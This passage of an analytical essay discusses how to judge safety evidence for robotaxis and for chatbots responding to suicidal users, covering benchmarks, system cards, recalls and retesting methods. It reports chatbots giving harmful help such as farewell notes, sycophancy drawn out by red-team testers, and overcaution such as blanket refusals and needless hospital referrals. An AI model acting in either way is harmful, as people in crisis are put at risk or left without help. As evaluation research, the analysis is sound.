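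Motorhead argues that the decline is real because crashes have grown faster than miles. In the first nine months of 2026, crashes with air bags involving Tesla's driver assistance rose by 186% off the highway, to 414, and by 160% on highways, to 536. A change in the mix of roads can't explain increases on both types, but more driving could. Testing this requires Tesla's mileage on each type of road over the same months. The federal reports also include crashes in which the driver had already taken over, as in Katy. The newsletter's figures justify asking Tesla for the mileage data, but they don't establish the claim in its title.

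### A good average and a bad exception

An average crash rate is the sum of each kind of situation's crash rate multiplied by its share of the miles. A situation that makes up a tiny share of the miles can therefore have a very high crash rate and hardly affect the average.

Suppose one mile in a million is on a flooded road, and robotaxis crash once in every ten flooded miles. Over 50 million miles, they would drive 50 flooded miles and crash five times. Adding those five crashes to Waymo's 64 in the IIHS study would raise its rate from 1.28 to 1.38 per million miles, still 66% below the human rate. Yet a passenger would face about a one-in-ten chance of a crash on each flooded mile.

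Two of Waymo's problems would not show up clearly in its crash rates. Waymo suspended service in Atlanta because its cars had trouble with floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026). The suspension prevents the crashes that would have shown how serious the problem was. In June 2026, Carscoops covered a Waymo recall under the headline "Waymo's Self-Driving Brain Can't Spot A Closed Freeway", but the published crash comparisons exclude freeways.

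Waymo argues that its cars must be able to handle many of the challenging situations that people face, since otherwise their crash rates could not be so low. This is right about situations that come up regularly in millions of miles a week, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car or another driver running a red light. But the argument does not extend to situations too rare to noticeably affect the crash rate, which are the ones Marcus and Koopman have in mind.

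Averages can also hide changes over time. Waymo combines the crashes of all its software versions because separating them would leave too few miles for each. A new version that was worse at one thing could run for months before the difference was visible in the combined data.

If 0.05% of messages to a chatbot show signs of suicidal thoughts, the chatbot could answer every one of them harmfully and still answer 99.95% of all messages well.

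Estimating the failure rate in one kind of situation requires counting only trials of that kind. If one mile in a million is flooded, Waymo's 271 million miles include about 271 flooded ones. Even if none of those miles had a crash, the upper bound from the rule of three would be about one crash per 90 flooded miles.

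## Testing chatbots on conversations about suicide

To estimate how often chatbots fail suicidal users, researchers need many examples of these conversations, most of which they have to write or simulate. Tests can give conflicting results even for the same model. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 and its sister model had got somewhat worse at discussing suicide and self-harm. Three months later, Vowels, Vowels and colleagues (2026) published *K-Bench*, a test of 125 model configurations in which Claude Fable 5 scored highest for handling risk. Both results can be right, because each depends on what the testers asked and what they counted as a good reply.

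### What a tester has to decide

| Choice | The easier option | What that option can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of risk | The user states suicidal intent | Users whose intent shows only in context |
| Length | A single message | Signs that build up slowly, and safeguards that weaken |
| User | A script or a simulated user | How people in crisis really write |
| Judge | Another language model | Cases on which clinicians themselves disagree |
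| Success | The chatbot refuses, or gives a crisis line's number | Whether the reply would help anyone |

Testers can send every chatbot the same scripted messages, which makes the scores comparable, but the script doesn't change in response to a bad reply. Another language model can play the user and react to each reply, though perhaps not as a suicidal person would. Real conversations avoid both problems, but their scores are harder to compare because two chatbots can't be tested on the same person in the same crisis.

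### Thirty questions, asked 100 times each

Ryan McBain of the RAND Corporation and colleagues published the best-known test with single messages in August 2025. Experts had sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, asked each model every question 100 times, and recorded whether each of the 9,000 replies answered the question directly.

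Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026) summarise the results in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions, and all three chatbots declined to answer the very-high-risk ones. The odds of a direct answer to questions that experts rated low, medium or high risk were not statistically different from the odds for very-low-risk ones. Psychiatric News' *Chatbots Offer Inconsistent Answers to Suicide-Related Queries* (2025) also notes this inconsistency at intermediate risk. ChatGPT answered high-risk questions directly 78% of the time, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*, while the chatbots often hesitated to answer questions from people looking for help.

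Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on newer models in *Beyond Simulations*. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a mental-health chatbot included in the comparison. The table gives the share of questions that each model answered directly.

| Experts' rating of the risk | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | Ash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very low | 100% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
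| Medium | 62% | 69% | 66% | 18% |
| High | 34% | 79% | 56% | 0% |
| Very high | 0% | 14% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

GPT-5 followed the experts' ratings fairly well, but its successor GPT-5.1 answered high-risk questions more often than medium-risk ones. Asking each question 100 times gives a precise rate for that question but doesn't widen the range of questions tested. GPT-5.1's 14% in the last row comes almost entirely from one of the six questions, which it answered directly 81% of the time.

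The medium-risk group includes both factual questions about methods and requests for advice from people having suicidal thoughts. A chatbot should answer the requests for advice directly and kindly, so a single percentage of direct answers for the group combines good replies with dangerous ones.

### Risk that only the context reveals

Most of McBain's questions mention suicide openly. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) also tested whether models detect a risk that the user doesn't state. They reviewed ten clinical guidelines and therapy manuals and included a summary of good practice in the models' instructions to get the best performance they could.

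In one test, a user mentioned having just lost a job, then asked a seemingly factual question about places whose answer could have helped someone attempt suicide. GPT-4o supplied the list, according to *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), an article on an app maker's website that summarizes published tests. Moore and colleagues found that larger and newer models also responded inappropriately to some critical situations.

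This exchange shows that the failure is possible but not how common it is. Moore and colleagues say they did not design their experiments as a benchmark, because therapy "is not a multiple choice test". Also, most people who ask that question are not suicidal, even among those who have just lost a job. A better test would send the question three times, once alone, once after good news and once after bad news. A model that uses the context should ask how the user is doing mainly after the bad news.

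Larger studies found the same weakness. *Between Help and Harm* (2025) used 2,046 messages from 12 public collections of text by real users, and reports that models handled indirect signs of a crisis poorly and often gave formulaic replies. According to MindSite News' *Chatbot Safety*, every model in Slingshot's comparison did well on direct questions about suicide. On subtler prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drug use, ChatGPT 5.2 gave harmful replies 42% of the time and Slingshot's own chatbot, Ash, did so 6% of the time. Slingshot has a commercial interest in that result, but the independent studies also found that models did worse on subtle prompts than on direct ones.

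### Longer conversations with newer models

The largest test so far is by Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies how AI systems behave. In August 2026, it published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 157 invented users in crisis and 77 model variants released since May 2024. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the 14 behaviours that automated judges looked for. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymised patterns from real conversations to make the invented users more realistic.

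The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide in these conversations, and they encouraged users to contact other people much more often than models like GPT-4o did. The remaining failures mostly occurred when the user framed the situation as a practical task. Recent models still wrote fiction about suicide when details suggested that the story was about the user, and a few helped with farewell notes. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that help and harm increasingly appear in the same reply, so a model may urge the user to seek support and then provide the text the user wanted. Such a reply would pass a test that checks only for a crisis line's number.

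Vowels and colleagues tested chatbots in conversations of up to 20 turns with 200 invented patients. Some patients were suicidal, some faced other dangers such as domestic violence, and some were at no risk. The models averaged 99.8 out of 100 on clinical judgement but only 79.9 on exploring risk, which means asking about things a clinician would need to know, such as the user's circumstances and what protects them. Scores for exploring risk ranged from 22.1 to 93.1 across configurations. A chatbot can therefore respond warmly and suggest professional help without finding out how much danger the person is in.

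To check whether these invented patients resemble real ones, the researchers compared their language with 50 real conversations, but the studies those conversations came from had excluded users at risk. The comparison shows that the simulation resembles people who are not in danger, but it can't show whether the simulated suicidal patients are realistic.

For *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026), clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the user's messages in 718 conversations and listed what a good reply should do in each. They weighted each item by importance, and a model's score is the share of the total weight that its final reply earns. Of the 25 models, the best scored 88.4% and the median was 71.4%.

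| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralising | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Recognise the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give suitable resources and next steps | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Calm the situation | 46.0% | 74.6% |

The models were better at avoiding harm than at giving help. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one resource or safety step that the clinician wanted. Rein and colleagues examined 200 of the conversations with such omissions and found that 94.5% offered some route to human help. The 5.5% that offered none work out at about 2% of all the conversations in which the model recognised the crisis.

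Long replies have more room to meet the criteria. The top model, Muse Spark 1.2, wrote 747 words in a typical reply, compared with 320 for the median model. Adjusting for length moved Muse Spark 1.2 from first place to seventh. A person in crisis may not read a reply that long. But the adjustment could penalize long replies too much, because a safety plan takes space.

Conversations with several user messages scored 68.5%, compared with 74.2% for those with one. The longer conversations may have been harder, so Rein and colleagues do not attribute the difference to safeguards weakening over time. They tried to measure any decline turn by turn but stopped because clinicians' ratings of individual turns agreed hardly more than chance would predict. Nearly all the longer conversations had only three user messages, so they provide little evidence about months of contact like Adam Raine's.

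In a separate set of 20 much longer conversations, with about 40 exchanges each, trained testers tried to make one small Google model fail. The testers succeeded in 18, most often by getting it to respond sycophantically. Because these were deliberate attacks on one model, the result doesn't show how often models fail in long conversations in general.

### OpenAI's results of October 2025

OpenAI published four main results on suicide and self-harm when it updated GPT-5 in October 2025. They come from different tests and use different points of comparison, so they can't be combined into a single measure of improvement.

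| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated grading of more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 91% of replies matched the behaviour OpenAI wanted, compared with 77% for the August version of GPT-5 |
| Clinicians' review of replies in difficult conversations (n = 630) | 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o |
| Difficult long conversations | More than 95% "reliability" |
| Agreement between clinicians who rated the replies | 71% to 77%, across suicide and the other topics they reviewed |

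The first result means the share of replies that fell short dropped from 23% to 9%, a reduction of about 61%. The second result gives only a relative change. A 52% reduction could be a fall in the share of undesired answers from 60% to 29%, or from 2% to about 1%.

The third result, a score above 95% in long conversations, does not show that the model is safer in them than in the 1,000 others, because the two sets contain different cases. OpenAI's chart of safety in long conversations also covers users who ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm. This is an important test of whether the model keeps refusing over time. But such requests make the danger explicit, so the test provides much less evidence about users who never make one.

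### How far clinicians agree

Agreement of 71% to 77% means that two clinicians often disagreed about whether the same reply was acceptable. How much better this is than chance depends on the share of replies they approved. If each clinician approved 80% of replies at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). If each approved half at random, they would agree 50% of the time, and OpenAI's figures would be well above chance.

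In *K-Bench*, clinicians gave the same answer 98.2% of the time on items about clinical judgement but only 65.7% of the time on how severe a patient's suicide risk was. In *DistressBench*, clinicians disagreed most about whether a reply had recognised the crisis, because some wanted the chatbot to name the distress and others accepted a reply that showed it had understood. A tester can fix this disagreement by writing a clearer rule, but disagreement about severity is harder to fix because it concerns the patient rather than the wording of the test.

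Automated judges often match the clinicians' consensus more closely than individual clinicians match one another. The judge in *K-Bench*, GPT-4o, agreed with the consensus on 94.2% of items, while pairs of clinicians agreed on 89.4%. The higher figure doesn't make GPT-4o a better clinician, because a consensus removes some of the individual raters' errors and is therefore easier to match than another person's rating. The judge also looks for specific things on a list, which is much easier than deciding what to say to someone in distress. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest score of the 25 models in *DistressBench*, yet it was one of the three judges whose combined verdicts best matched the clinicians'.

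### Why hard-case scores are not failure rates

OpenAI chose its 1,000 conversations for their difficulty, so a 9% failure rate on them could correspond to very different failure rates in use. Suppose the model fails in 9% of hard conversations about suicide and 0.1% of the rest. If 2% of conversations about suicide are hard, its overall failure rate in these conversations is about 0.3%. If 20% are hard, the rate is about 1.9%.

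Testing on hard cases can also exaggerate progress. If engineers collect cases on which existing models fail, the collection covers those models' weaknesses better than a new model's. A new model that failed just as often, but on different messages, would appear to be a large improvement. OpenAI can avoid this by regularly adding cases on which the newest model fails.

Stamatis and colleagues compared test results with real use by examining 20,000 conversations that users of Ash had agreed to share. A language model flagged those that seemed to involve suicide or self-injury, and clinicians reviewed the flagged conversations that the product's separate safety software had missed. They found three cases of self-injury without suicidal intent in which the user received no crisis resources, and no such cases of suicide risk. These three were 0.38% of the flagged conversations, which implies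 that about 790 were flagged.

Ash failed much more often on the published test questions than in the audit, but the two results aren't directly comparable. The researchers tested only Ash's language model on those questions, while real users also had the safety software. The tests also measured whether Ash gave direct or harmful answers, while the audit measured whether users received crisis resources. Transluce found that a reply can provide a crisis line's number and still be harmful. Even with no failures in 790 conversations, the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.4%, by the rule of three.

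### System cards from 2026

AI companies publish safety results for new models in documents called system cards. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) includes three tests on self-harm, a category that covers suicide. Each test measures the share of replies that did not break OpenAI's rules.

| Test | GPT-5.5 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult conversations based on real use | 84.4% | 93.7% | 93.4% |
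| Difficult cases for users under 18 | 95.8% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Long conversations with simulated users | 83.9% | 96.7% | 90.1% |

The new model matched its predecessor on the first test, but on the third the share of bad replies tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released it anyway, saying that it had seen no increase in undesirable replies during trials with real users and would investigate the discrepancy.

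The simulated users may expose weaknesses that real users rarely encounter. The live product also has safeguards that OpenAI leaves out of these tests. But messages with signs of suicidal thoughts are so rare that a live trial may have included too few to reveal the change. Until OpenAI explains the discrepancy, the fall in the third test remains a concern despite the live trial.

The 91% from October 2025 is the share of replies that showed the behavior OpenAI wanted, while the 93.4% is the share that did not break its rules, so the two should not be compared. A cold refusal, for example, could follow the rules without being the reply OpenAI wanted. OpenAI also warns that its tests and graders change over time.

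In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* described tests in which the user's intent is typically not clear from any single message but can be clear from the whole conversation. OpenAI reports significant gains over earlier models on these tests. Compared with questions that mention suicide, these tests much more directly address the weakness that Moore and colleagues found.

Anthropic's results also rose and then fell. According to *Section 8*, a set of outside notes on the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the model responded appropriately in 94% of multi-turn conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. The notes link the improvement to updated graders, so some of it may reflect a change in the scoring. Results declined in June, and Anthropic largely corrected the decline by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the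 model receives in the company's own app. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticizes the company for reporting the decline quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Anthropic did mention it in the card's summary, but after saying that the models performed much like earlier ones.

A correction in the system prompt doesn't necessarily reach people who use the model through another company's software, which may have different instructions. Transluce found that consumer apps were generally no safer than the same models without the app, apart from their banners with crisis resources. In one published test that Moen cites, a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner for only four of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal thoughts.

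### Explicit and indirect prompts as tests of understanding

A model can pass every explicit prompt by learning to respond to certain words with sympathy and a crisis line's number. An indirect prompt like Moore's requires the model to connect two ordinary statements and infer why the person might be asking. Good results on explicit prompts are therefore weak evidence that a model understands the user's situation.

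A model may fail on an indirect prompt because it does not connect the statements. It may also connect them but judge the danger too unlikely to mention, which would often be correct, or recognise the danger and complete the task anyway. The replies in which Transluce found both concern and harmful help fit the last explanation best, since a model that had missed the danger would have no reason to express concern.

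Rein and colleagues tried to determine whether models missed criteria through inability or preference. They showed models a reply of their own that had missed something the clinicians wanted, next to a reply that included it, and asked which was better to send. They then revealed the missing criterion and asked which reply met it. For only 4.1% of the weight they had lost, models could not tell the replies apart even after seeing the criterion. For 85%, they identified the right reply after seeing the criterion but had not preferred it before. Models often defended the omission in their explanations, including 39.4% of the time when resources were missing.

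Most of the shortfall therefore doesn't come from an inability to recognise what the clinicians wanted. But choosing between two finished replies is easier than noticing a danger without a hint, so this experiment does not show that the models would notice it themselves. Some clearly don't, such as Llama 4 Maverick, which met only 20.2% of the criteria for recognising the crisis.

### The cost of too much caution

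A test that counts every refusal as a success will favour chatbots that leave people without help. In *DistressBench*, one model returned no text in 7.5% of conversations, apparently because of a safety filter. The filter was also poorly targeted, blocking 34.2% of conversations in which the user was becoming more agitated but only 0.8% of those about planning a suicide. A test that rewards refusal would have passed these empty replies, but Rein and colleagues gave them a score of zero.

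Curt refusals can discourage people from seeking help, including those who have not told anyone else. Elbarbary and colleagues cite a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, in which 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. These self-reports can't prove that Replika caused the change, but they suggest that automatically ending such conversations could also do harm.

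Needless referrals also have drawbacks. In another study that Elbarbary and colleagues review, GPT-4o recommended hospital for every veteran it assessed, however urgent the case. Sending everyone to hospital misses no emergencies, but it doesn't help anyone decide who urgently needs a bed. A person who mentions a passing thought of suicide and is told to go to hospital may also be less honest next time.

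A safety score can hide excessive refusals. Ash would score well for answering none of the high-risk questions directly, but it also declined to answer about 95% of the very-low-risk ones. Some tests now measure both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved both at handling harmful requests safely and at helping with legitimate ones. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects but gave undesirable replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models.

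Even with both measures, someone has to decide how much each error matters. Anthropic's *Protecting well being of users* acknowledges that users' intentions are often ambiguous and that the right response is not always clear. For example, a chatbot might ask a novelist who is writing about suicide whether they are all right. The novelist could answer in a few seconds, and the same question could give someone writing about themselves a chance to say so, whereas refusing to discuss the novel would help neither of them.

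## Judging whether a fix covers the whole class of failures

After a company fixes a failure, the system may handle the case that failed but still fail on others of the same kind, so repeating that case is not enough to judge the fix. Marcus and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about this problem in 2022, and their dispute suggests a way to judge repairs to cars and chatbots.

### Retesting six failed prompts

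In 2020, Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis published problems that GPT-3 had answered badly. In one, a thirsty person with a cold adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued the story with "You are now dead." In June 2022, Alexander gave six of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3, and it got four clearly right, according to *My Bet*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. It also got five to seven right out of nine prompts that the older GPT-2 had failed.

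Alexander argued that such examples don't reveal a permanent limit, because the next model usually gets them right within a year or two, but he did not claim that this proves understanding. ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, would greet a user again in the middle of an hour-long conversation, and a programmer could fix that without making ELIZA intelligent.

Marcus replied the next day that OpenAI might have added the published examples to its training data, which outsiders could not check. Alexander had partly anticipated this by trying a similar example alongside each original, and concluded that OpenAI had not patched them by hand. His test is decent evidence against a patch for the exact wording, but weaker evidence against one that covers close variants.

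Davis made the more serious objection that Alexander had retested only prompts the old version got wrong, and so could not have noticed anything that had got worse. When Davis ran the full set of questions, the improvement was much smaller. The new version gave fewer absurd answers and some newly correct ones, but some answers had got worse.

Retesting only the questions a language model failed can make it look better even when nothing has changed, because the model chooses its words partly at random. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly. It fails about 50 of them. If someone retests those 50 on an identical model, about 25 will now pass, so half the flaws will seem fixed. About 25 of the questions that passed the first time would now fail, but the retest doesn't include them.

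Marcus also offered to bet that he and Davis could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day of getting access. Scott Alexander declined because he expected them to succeed. He had claimed only that particular problems would go away. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had failed. The two predictions are compatible, since known failures can disappear while new ones remain easy to find.

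### The bet on image models

Alexander bet Vitor, a reader who thought image models could not follow detailed instructions without a world model. They agreed on five prompts. One asked for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven holding a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder. The best model of June 2025 would draw ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, at least one of its ten images was right in every detail. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* gives the results.

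| Date | Model | Prompts drawn correctly | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Google Imagen | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | The same images | 1 of 5 | Evaluators at Surge, a data-labelling company |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 | Surge |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | Alexander, with the agreement of Gwern, the bet's official judge |

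The first two rows show why the person who hopes for a pass should not do the scoring. The bet's terms were also generous. A model that drew each scene correctly only one time in five would have an 89% chance of at least one correct image of a given scene in ten tries (1 − 0.8^10) and about a 99% chance of winning. GPT-4o did better than the terms required, since all its winning images were first attempts.

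In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* (July 2025), Marcus accepted that Alexander had won his bet but denied that image models had mastered the general skill of building a whole from its parts. He argued that a company can produce extra training data for any known problem without finding a general solution. When he asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, it failed four times in a row.

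Marcus took the contrast between old and new prompts as evidence that the skill was not robust, but his new prompts were also much harder. The stage scene has more figures than any scene in the bet, and several of them have an unusual number of limbs, heads or wheels. Marcus also tried a new prompt much closer to the originals, in which a scientist at a nightclub balances a red basketball on a blue frisbee, and GPT-4o drew it correctly. Although it is only one prompt, this is the most informative result in the exchange because the prompt was new and about as difficult as the originals. It suggests that GPT-4o had learned something more general than five famous pictures, and that it began to fail as the scenes got more complicated. Alexander found the same limit with an elaborate prompt of his own.

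Marcus predicted that such counterexamples would still be easy to find at the end of 2027, because of limits inherent in language models. Image models have improved since then. In April 2026, Willison (2026) posted a picture by ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut riding a pelican riding a bicycle. This doesn't refute the prediction, because it is one picture and people had been testing image models with horses on astronauts since 2022. Someone will also have to define "easy to find" before the end of 2027, because a person with unlimited attempts can find a failure in almost any system.

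### A procedure for judging a fix

The dispute suggests five steps:

1. Define the class of failure before making the fix. If the class is one prompt, any patch will pass. If it is "understanding the world", no fix can pass, because a single new mistake refutes it. A useful definition lists the features that put a case in the class and sets an acceptable failure rate, such as one illegal pass per 100,000 encounters with a stopped school bus.
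2. Write fresh held-out cases. Someone who didn't work on the fix should write them, and they should be about as difficult as the original failure. Testers need new ones each time, as they do with altered puzzles.
3. Retest what used to pass, with as many attempts as the old failures get.
4. Measure false alarms. A car that stops for every large yellow vehicle will never illegally pass a school bus, but it will also block traffic behind parked delivery vans.
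5. Watch the rate in use, which means counting encounters as well as failures. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one in 100,000 takes about 300,000 encounters without a failure.

The first step, defining the class of failures, is the hardest to do honestly after the event, because by then the company knows which cases its fix handles and can define the class to match.

### Tesla's visibility update

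On June 28, 2024, the day after Tesla reported the fatal November 2023 crash to the government, it began developing an update to the software that detects poor camera visibility. By Tesla's own later analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes that NHTSA had identified.

Even this modest result may overstate the update's effect. "Affected" could mean only that the driver would have got an earlier alert, which might not have prevented the crash. The nine crashes are also not a held-out test, since Tesla knew of at least one of them when it started work on the update. If the class is crashes in which the cameras could not see properly and the software failed to warn the driver in time, the update probably would not affect most of them. But the sample is tiny, and even if it were random, three out of nine would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to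 70%.

Tesla has also said, including on an earnings call in April 2025, that a new way of reading the cameras' raw signal eliminated the glare problem. Even if that is true, the change doesn't cover airborne dust, which NHTSA also lists among the conditions the software failed to detect.

Nobody outside Tesla could carry out the later steps of the procedure. When NHTSA upgraded its investigation in March 2026, it did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so it could not compare crash rates with and without the update. An outsider would also need the number of false alarms. Drivers learn to ignore a detector that gives false alarms in ordinary evening sun, and the update would then do less good on the road than in Tesla's analysis.

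### Waymo's school-bus recall

The records are much better for Waymo's robotaxis, which repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software has a feature that keeps the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Some cars then stopped correctly for a school bus but drove on because the software classified them as blocking it or another priority vehicle.

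The defect was a case of backsliding. The feature predated the August release, but according to Waymo it caused this behaviour only afterwards. A routine retest of stopped school buses might have caught it. Philip Koopman, the safety engineer who commented on the Fontana crash, argues in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that if the failures were new, Waymo's millions of earlier miles were evidence about different software.

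| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| September 22, 2025 | First known case of the behaviour |
| November 5 to 17 | Waymo installs the fix on all affected cars |
| Late November | Austin's school district has counted 19 violations since the school year began |
| December 1 | Austin issues its 20th citation |
| December 10 | Waymo files the recall report, covering 3,067 cars |
| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
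| November 6, 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo linked 12 citations, all from before November 17, to the behaviour it had fixed. Austin had counted 19 violations by late November, so for at least seven, either the cause was different or Waymo had not traced it. The fix addressed one mechanism, but the school district cared about every car that passed a stopped bus.

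It is hard to tell from Austin's numbers whether the fix helped. The first 19 violations occurred over about three months of school, or roughly 1.5 a week. The next five occurred over about eight weeks, but if schools were closed for three of those, the rate was about one a week. If the rate had not changed, there would still have been about a one-in-four chance of five or fewer violations in that period. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that five of the first 19 came after Waymo told the district on November 5 that the updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that had not yet received the update, which did not reach the whole fleet until November 17.

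In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot for a four-hour test with two cars. Waymo's cars committed two or three more violations afterward. A test of that size could hardly have ruled out rare failures. A car that fails at one stopped bus in 1,000 has an 82% chance of getting through 200 staged encounters without a mistake. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, according to its safety chief (quoted in Education Week, 2026), so even that failure rate would produce regular violations.

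### The inquiries into the school-bus fix

NHTSA's new inquiry covers 2,895 cars. It is a recall query, which examines whether an earlier recall fixed the defect and can lead to another. Most of the incidents the agency had identified came after November 17, 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The fix therefore did not eliminate the class of failures, but it may still have made them less frequent, because the period after the fix is much longer than the period before it. For example, if there were 20 incidents in the two months before the fix and 25 in the seven school months after it, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate fell by almost two-thirds. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change in rate because the agency keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo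 School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes.

Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. If Austin's rate had stayed at one a week, the roughly 20 school weeks since then would have produced about 20 citations, so zero would be strong evidence that something changed. Waymo's later changes may have fixed the problem, which the November update did not. The cars may also have spent less time near school buses, and citations depend on someone recording the violation. Austin has cameras on all 519 of its buses, but reports from Atlanta have depended on people seeing the violations.

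The NTSB is investigating the Austin incidents separately and has not determined their probable cause. Its preliminary account of one, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), shows how a failure can persist even when a fix works. In the incident it describes, on January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

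Waymo's update changed the software to stay put rather than move out of another vehicle's way. Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that this part failed on January 12. But a child crossing the road is in the same danger whether the software or the assistant makes the mistake. Whether the incident counts against the fix depends on how the class of failures is defined, so someone has to settle the definition beforehand.

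Waymo also defended the update by saying it had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record was far worse than that of human drivers, perhaps by a factor of ten. Settling this would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered. Austin records more than 7,000 illegal passes a year, so Waymo's 24 are a tiny share, but Waymos are also a tiny share of the city's traffic. The comparison also doesn't show whether the fix worked. Koopman notes that only about 2% of drivers caught by Austin's cameras do it again. All the affected Waymos run the same software, so a violation by one should have led to a correction in all of them.

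Two later recalls suggest that the class may be wider than school buses. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless cars twice, once because some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals and once because some had entered closed freeway lanes. The first failure closely resembles the school-bus failure, since in both the car stops and then moves off too soon. If engineers in 2025 had defined the class as moving off before whoever controls the traffic allows it, their tests would have included police officers and crossing guards. The second failure also had a precedent, as *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) had reported in June that Waymo recalled cars for driving past ramp closures into construction sites. These resemblances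 are a good reason to test for shared causes, though failures that look alike can have different ones.

### OpenAI's product changes

OpenAI has changed how it responds to suicidal users and who may learn of their distress. It has retrained its models, and it routes sensitive conversations to safer models, including reasoning models. Parental controls can alert a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's, and adults can name a trusted contact in advance to receive similar alerts.

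Routing helps only in conversations that the router recognises as sensitive. Suppose the ordinary model replies badly in 10% of conversations with suicidal users and the safer model in 2%. If the router catches 70% of these conversations, the overall failure rate falls to 4.4%:

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%

But the conversations the router misses are probably those with indirect signs of danger, which the ordinary model also handles worst. If the ordinary model fails in 25% of the missed conversations, and its failure rate across all conversations is still 10%, routing lowers the overall rate only to 8.9%. A company should therefore test the router and the models together, and report results separately for users who never say they are suicidal.

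OpenAI's process, as it described it in October 2025, is to define the potential harms, measure them, have outside experts review the definitions, change the model or the product, and measure again. This follows the first and last steps of the procedure well but is weak on held-out cases. OpenAI uses the same detailed guides to teach the model what a good reply is and to track its performance, so a mistake in a guide would affect both the training and the score. The 65% fall in unsatisfactory replies in real use has the same problem. The clinicians' ratings are a better check because a clinician can object to a reply that follows the guide.

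OpenAI's fixes can also stop working in later models. One of its 2026 models gave three times as many bad replies in simulated long conversations as its predecessor, and OpenAI found this only because it repeated an old test on the new model.

Alerts can bring a user's distress to the attention of parents or trusted contacts, but they don't improve the chatbot's replies. In the Raine case, OpenAI's software allegedly flagged many of Adam's messages, but his parents discovered the conversations only after his death. An alert might have reached them in time if they had linked their account to his. Zane Shamblin was 23, so parental controls would not have covered him, and a trusted contact would have helped only if he had already chosen one. People who hide their distress from everyone may be the least likely to choose one.

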